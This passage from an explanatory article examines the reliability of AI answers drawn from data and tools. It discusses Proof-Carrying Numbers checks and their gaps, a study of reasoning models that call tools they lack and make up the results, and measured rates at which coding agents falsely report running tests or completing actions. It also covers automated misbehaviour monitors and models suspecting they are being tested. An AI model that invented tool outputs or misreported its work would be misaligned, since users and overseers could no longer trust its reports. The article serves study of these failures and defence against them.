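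Fixed functions have their own drawbacks. The system can't yet answer a question that needs two of them in sequence, such as how many bearings are in stock for a certain machine, which requires looking up the part number first. A mistake in a reviewed function affects every answer that uses it. Choosing the right function also gets harder as the list grows. De Costa and colleagues cite a study in which cutting the number of tools from 46 to 19 improved both the choice of tool and the response time. They also describe the question "how many work orders are filed against SG2", which the main agent might send to the equipment agent because SG2 is a piece of equipment. The equipment agent would find nothing, and the main agent would have to try again.

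### Proof-Carrying Numbers

Even if the right figure reaches the context, the model can change it while writing the answer. Proof-Carrying Numbers, Solatorio's proposal whose rounding rules appear above, is meant to catch this error. The database returns each figure as a record with an identifier, the quantity, the entity, the date, the value and the unit. The model must attach the record's identifier to every number it takes from the data. Before the answer appears on screen, a separate program looks up the record and compares its value with the number in the answer under the chosen rule, such as exact equality or agreement after rounding.

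If the number matches, the program then adds a mark that shows its source. If the number has an identifier but doesn't match, the program adds a warning. A number with no identifier appears without a mark. The program ignores any "verified" or tick that the model writes next to a number, so neither a mistaken model nor a malicious web page can fake the check.

Solatorio proves that a number gets the mark only if a matching record exists. The proof is short because the program does nothing but test for a match, and the guarantee covers no more than that. Here is what it would do with six sentences about the invented company, with exact equality as the rule:

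| Sentence | Record attached | Result | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "2025 revenue was 48,210 thousand dollars" | 2025 revenue | Mark | Yes |
| "2025 revenue was 42,810 thousand dollars" | 2025 revenue | Warning | No |
| "2025 revenue was 42,300 thousand dollars" | 2024 revenue | Mark | No |
| "2025 revenue was $48,210" | 2025 revenue | Mark, in the sample program | No |
| "Revenue grew 14.0%" | None | No mark | Yes |
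| "Revenue grew 12.3%" | None | No mark | No |

The third sentence gets the mark because the program compares the number with the record the model named and doesn't check the words around it. A reader who inspected the source would see the year 2024, but the mark makes readers less likely to inspect it. The fourth gets the mark because Solatorio's sample program stores the value, country, date and indicator but no unit, although the formal definition converts units first. The program also doesn't check whether revenue was the right statistic to quote. If the user wanted to know how well the company is doing, profit might have been a better answer, but a correct revenue figure would still pass.

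In Solatorio's demonstration, the database gave Philippine economic growth in 2024 as 5.69201612823412%, and the model wrote that growth "is projected to be 5.69%". With exact equality as the test, the program warned about the harmless rounding. It checked only the number, so it could not flag "projected", although nothing in the record described the figure as a projection.

The last two sentences in the table show the most important limit for financial questions. A growth rate isn't in the database, so the program can't distinguish a right one from a wrong one. Solatorio suggests extending the method to ratios and totals by having the program recompute them from the underlying records. It would then reject 12.3% if the developer had set the formula for growth. If the model supplied the formula, it could divide by 2025 revenue, and the program would confirm the wrong rate.

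The method also depends on the model attaching identifiers. Solatorio reports that early experiments suggest models do so reasonably often, but gives no rate. If a model left the identifier off one number in five, readers would see many correct figures without a mark and might stop treating a missing mark as a warning.

### Calls to tools that do not exist

A model can also call a tool it doesn't have. In a well-built system the call fails with an error message, but the model may go on to write the tool's reply itself. Asked for the current time in a village, it might invent both a clock function and the time that function supposedly returned. The invented time is more persuasive than an ordinary invented claim because it looks like the output of a program.

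In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested whether training a model to reason makes this more common. They wrote requests that each required a specific tool, covering 296 tools in total, and then withheld that tool. In one test the model had no tools, and in the other it had an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. The right response was to say that the necessary tool was missing. A language model judged whether the answer instead made up a tool or used the irrelevant one.

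The table shows the percentage of requests that failed, before and after each change:

| Change | No tool | Irrelevant tool |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained to call tools without reasoning first | 34.8 → 41.4 | 54.7 → 63.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained to reason and then call tools | 34.8 → 90.2 | 54.7 → 100 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, compared with a version trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 34.8 → 74.3 | 54.7 → 78.7 |
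| Llama 3.1 8B, compared with a version trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 62.5 → 96.3 | 99.7 → 100 |
| Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning mode switched on | 4.1 → 5.4 | 36.2 → 56.8 |
| Qwen3-32B, with its reasoning mode switched on | 5.1 → 8.8 | 46.6 → 50.7 |

The argument rests mainly on the first two rows, which compare versions trained on the same data with the same rewards. Only the second had to write out its reasoning. Yin and colleagues conclude that the increase in calls to missing tools is associated with reasoning more than with this kind of training in general. But the second version also learned the task far better. Its tool-use score rose from 0.22 to 0.45, compared with 0.28 for the first. It may call missing tools more often because it learned more thoroughly that calling tools earns rewards, and reasoning may have contributed only by helping it learn this faster.

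Two further experiments narrow down the explanation. Training the same model on school maths problems without tools also increased the failures, so practice with tools can't be the whole cause. The model that reasoned before calling tools got only slightly worse at following instructions in general, scoring 59.8 instead of 62.4 on one standard test and 59.4 instead of 60.8 on another.

The evidence from the reasoning switch is weaker than it looks in the table. With 296 requests per test, three of the four increases for the Qwen3 models amount to between 4 and 12 requests, which could be chance. Only the rise from 36.2% to 56.8% is clearly real. The test without tools is also somewhat leading, since its requests name the tool, as in "Please use the get_restaurant_address tool". When a model responds as if it had the tool, the error is partly due to the request implying that the tool is available.

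Yin and colleagues found that the maths training had changed the model's internal activity much more on tool requests than on maths problems. This could be specific to tools, or it could happen with any input unlike the training problems. A simple classifier that read the model's late layers could tell correct responses from failures a little over 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so a warning system built on it would miss many failures.

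Telling the model not to use tools it didn't have only lowered its failure rate without tools from 90.2% to 87.5%. Further training on pairs of good and bad responses, some with the tool available and some without, lowered the rate to 55.8%, but the score for using tools also fell, from 0.45 to 0.34. Yin and colleagues call such a trade-off unavoidable, but results from one training method on one small model aren't enough to establish that. The retrained model still used tools better than the original Qwen2.5-7B but also made them up more often.

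### False reports of actions

Coding agents often end with a summary of what they did, which may falsely say that they ran the tests or opened a file. OpenAI measures this on coding tasks chosen to provoke it, counting false claims about completed actions, tool access, checks and ongoing background work. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol made such claims four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI describes Astra's rate as very low, but its text gives no percentage for either model.

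A later appendix to the same system card gives rates for the test with a missing search tool. In 77.8% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol did not mention in its final message that search was unavailable, compared with 1.6% for Astra. Sol's rate is nearly 50 times Astra's, whereas the main text reports a factor of ten from an earlier version of the test. The ratio between two models evidently depends heavily on the version of the test, particularly when one rate is close to zero. When OpenAI gave Astra a time limit, from four minutes to a simulated year, Astra's rate was between 2.5% and 3.3%.

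This test resembles the one by Yin and colleagues, because the right response in both is to admit that a tool is missing. Sol and Astra are both reasoning models, so strong reasoning doesn't necessarily lead to a high rate. The training must make a large difference, although OpenAI doesn't say which part of the training was responsible.

OpenAI ran both tests without the standing instructions that its products include to discourage such deception, so neither result is an estimate for ordinary use. A simulation using 54,218 real coding tasks from OpenAI employees is closer to normal work. An automatic monitor flagged less serious misbehaviour in 13.6% of tasks for Astra and 19.5% for Sol. This category typically involves overstated confidence and exaggerated success, but it includes other faults, so false reports alone must be rarer. Astra's reasoning also showed suspicion of a test more often,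 in 9.6% of tasks against 2.8% for Sol, and that suspicion may have reduced its misbehaviour.

Anthropic's models seem to have improved in a similar way. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a vendor's blog post, reports a rate of dishonest summaries of coding work of 4.6% for the new models, compared with 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. The figures are second-hand, credited to Anthropic's system card. Rates this high suggest that Anthropic also chose tasks likely to produce dishonest summaries.

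False reports of actions are easier to catch than most invented claims because the program that carries out the calls can log them. If the model writes that it used the calculator to get 12.3%, and the log contains no such call, another program can flag the sentence without needing data on the company's revenue. If the call is in the log, the expression is there too, so a reader can see that the model divided by 48,210.
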